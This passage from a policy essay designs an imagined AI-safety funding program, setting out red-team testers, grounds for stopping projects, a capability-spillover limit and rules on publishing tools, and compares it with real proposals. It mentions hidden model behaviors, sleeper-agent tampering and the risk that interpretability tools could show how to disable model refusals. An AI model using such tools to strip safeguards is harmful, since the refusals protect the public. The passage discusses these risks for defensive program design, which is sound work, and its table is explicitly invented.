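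Neither arrangement directly rewards attackers for finding serious weaknesses. Paying for each successful attack would encourage trivial ones, so the imagined program might pay a fixed fee plus a bonus for attacks that outside experts judge important. Attackers who are independent of the builders may still depend on the agency. ARIA wants the partner that helps design the testing arena for its Scaling Trust program to act as an extension of ARIA's team.

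The testers' budget is also tight. They would get $1.5 million a year to build the test models, run the audits and attack the tools, while ARIA expects to pay more than $2 million a year for attackers alone. Testing would take 15 percent of the program's budget, compared with about a quarter at IARPA. Raising that share to 25 percent would take the entire reserve, so a manager who expects strong attacks should spend less on the builders.

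### Reviewing the goal every nine months

At months 9, 18, 27 and 36, the manager and the agency's leaders would ask whether they would start the same program today. The reviews at months 9 and 27 would come three months before the agency chooses teams for the next phase, so a change to the program could still affect those awards.

DARPA planned to rewrite AI Forge's list of challenges every six months, while ARIA and its builders choose a new target every eight weeks. Frequent reviews can disrupt teams, but the greater danger is that leaders keep replacing hard goals with easier ones without admitting that the program failed. Changing a goal should therefore require the same approval as starting a program, along with a dated statement of the evidence that changed. Under this rule, ARIA would have had to justify its move from gatekeepers to cybersecurity as a new use of the money.

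### Three grounds for stopping a project

Every quarter, the testers would complete a one-page record for each team, comparing its tool with the best one that outsiders can already get. The agency would review any project whose tool failed to beat that one by at least 10 points for two quarters in a row.

To measure spillover, the testers would run a trial midway through each 18-month phase. One group of engineers would use the tool to improve a model's general ability, while an equally skilled group worked without it. The testers would then estimate how much training compute the tool saves, with a limit of 5 percent.

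The table shows invented records for three teams in the last phase. Each entry gives the previous quarter's figure, then the latest.

| Quarterly record | Method fails | Companies now do the work | Spillover exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviors found with no tool | 40% → 41% | 40% → 41% | 40% → 41% |
| Found with the best available tool | 45% → 46% | 45% → 62% | 45% → 46% |
| Found with the team's tool | 48% → 47% | 64% → 65% | 64% → 68% |
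| Gain over the best available tool | 3 → 1 points | 19 → 3 points | 19 → 22 points |
| Companies promising outsiders an equal tool within a year | 0 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 → 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 → 0 of 5 |
| Computing saved, in the latest trial | 0% → 0% | 1% → 1% | 1% → 8% |

If the team's tool adds little even though other tools have barely improved, that suggests the method has failed. The agency should still review the case before ending the project, because the measurement is noisy. With 200 audits using each tool, the measured gain would typically be off by about 5 points. A good tool with a true gain of 15 points would have a 2.5 percent chance of measuring below 10 in both quarters of a given consecutive pair, and an 11 percent chance of doing so for at least one pair in an 18-month phase. A weak tool with a true gain of 5 points would have a 71 percent chance of measuring below 10 in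 both of the first two quarters. These figures assume the audits are independent. If the testers reused only 14 behaviors many times each, the errors would be larger.

When companies take over the work, the team's own results look as good as before, so a manager who checked only whether the tool still worked would keep paying for it even though auditors could get one nearly as good elsewhere. The testers should try the company's tool on the hidden models before the agency acts, as the table assumes. If the company could withdraw its tool at any time, the agency might pay a few people to maintain an independent version and spend the rest of the money elsewhere. If the gain were low in only one quarter, the manager in this example would wait for another test or call an early review of the goal.

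Excessive spillover is the hardest reason to act on, because the team responsible otherwise looks like the program's best. The agency should therefore set the limit before it has a favorite. A 5 percent limit is crude, since a company that spends $10 billion a year on training could still save $500 million, more than 12 times the program's budget. A 1 percent limit would be safer, but a small trial could not reliably tell a 1 percent saving from none. No one knows the right limit, because in the model of safety's shortfall it depends on how much safety each gain in capability requires.

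If a tool exceeded the limit, the agency would pause the project and withhold the tool. The team might be able to redesign it, for example so that an auditor could learn that a hidden behavior exists without seeing how the model reasons. The team might also object that safety research needs more capable models. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* argues that safety researchers can leave building them to the rest of the field. Even if the project stopped, the researchers could take what they had learned to a company.

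### Who decides

A program manager can act quickly but may want to protect the teams they chose. A panel is more accountable but slower. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a US office to protect AI models from secret tampering. Its director would need a majority vote from a committee of three senior officials to move money between activities or start new ones. The committee would meet quarterly, so a director who found a problem the day after a meeting could wait three months for a vote. An outside body has less stake in the program's success, but it knows less about the work and may depend on AI companies for access to their models.

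Who should decide to stop depends on the reason for stopping. The manager is well placed to judge whether a method has failed, because the testers supply the evidence. The head of the manager's office should decide whether companies have taken over the work, since the manager could lose a program by admitting it. An outside body should rule on spillover, because the manager and the team will both want to keep their best tool. Its members should not work for an AI company or a funded team. NSF applied a similar rule when it barred employees of its two philanthropic partners from taking part in proposals.

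Pausing a project can be quicker than ending it, because the agency can reverse a pause. Any of the three could order a pause immediately, for up to 30 days. A team in the last phase spends about $330,000 a month, so the agency could afford a mistaken pause even if it kept paying all the team's costs. Ending a project would require published reasons. In Ammann's program, ARIA reserves the right to make no awards in a given round, to pause the call or to close it early. This lets ARIA act fast, but applicants cannot tell what would lead it to take these steps.

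### Publishing results without helping attackers

Publishing the tools would let a bank check how its auditor works. But a tool that finds the internal signals behind a model's refusal to help build a weapon may also show people how to switch off that refusal in any model they can download.

ARIA's cybersecurity teams must publish their specifications and proofs but keep ownership of their software. If a team takes no steps toward putting its software into use within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or require the team to release it. Miyazono's proposed office would announce in advance when it would declassify tools and data, and would publish summaries of its first studies after 180 days.

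The imagined program could publish test scores and failed methods every quarter, and release the hidden models once the testers had replaced them. Developers would hear about attacks on their models 90 days before the public. The program would release its tools at the end of each phase unless the outside body found too much spillover or a serious risk of misuse. That body's decision to withhold a tool would expire after a year unless the body gave new reasons, because the agency might otherwise keep a tool secret just to avoid criticism.

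### How published proposals compare

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* planned to spend about the same total, $40 million, in five months of 2025, or $8 million a month, nearly ten times the imagined program's average. Spending quickly suits a fast-moving field, but it leaves less time to see which early projects work before committing the rest of the money.

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a broader plan from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), recommends grants, prizes, tax credits and government promises to buy interpretable systems. The plan would give the imagined program's tools a likely customer, which they lack. But it sets no rules for ending projects, and it promotes interpretability partly to speed up the adoption of AI.

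| Program or proposal | Money | Guard against funding capability work | Testing | Changing or ending work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined program | $40 million over four years | Question to applicants, company check, 5 percent limit | Separate testers and attackers | Three grounds for stopping, regular review of the goal |
| NSF | $20 million planned over two years | Excludes safety gains that come mainly from better standard performance | Teams validate their own methods | Standard grants of up to four years |
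| Schmidt Sciences interpretability pilot | $0.3 million to $1 million per project | Excludes work such as improving a model's reasoning | Methods should beat those without access to a model's internals | Possible larger program if the pilot shows progress |
| Miyazono | $250 million pilot | None proposed | Attackers and defenders, two groups per task | Budget review after 180 days |
| FAS | No total given | None proposed | Agreements to attack AI systems and repair the flaws | None proposed |

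NSF first announced $10.9 million in awards from its program. The program's exclusion helps screen applications, but it would not catch spillover that appears after a project begins. Miyazono's plan is stronger on attacks, and funding two groups for each task would let the office compare their results. Schmidt Sciences tells grantees in its interpretability pilot that progress meetings are not evaluations, which may make them more willing to admit problems. The imagined program could encourage similar candor by leaving scoring to the testers and using the manager's meetings to help teams.

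Cost may be one reason none of these proposals sets a numerical limit on spillover. If a trial cost $200,000 for engineers and computing, testing each team once in each of the two longer phases would cost $1.2 million, a fifth of the testers' budget. That is reasonable for awards of $3 million or $6 million. For a $300,000 project of the kind Schmidt Sciences funds, the trial would cost two-thirds as much as the research, so an exclusion at the application stage and a manager's judgment would be better.
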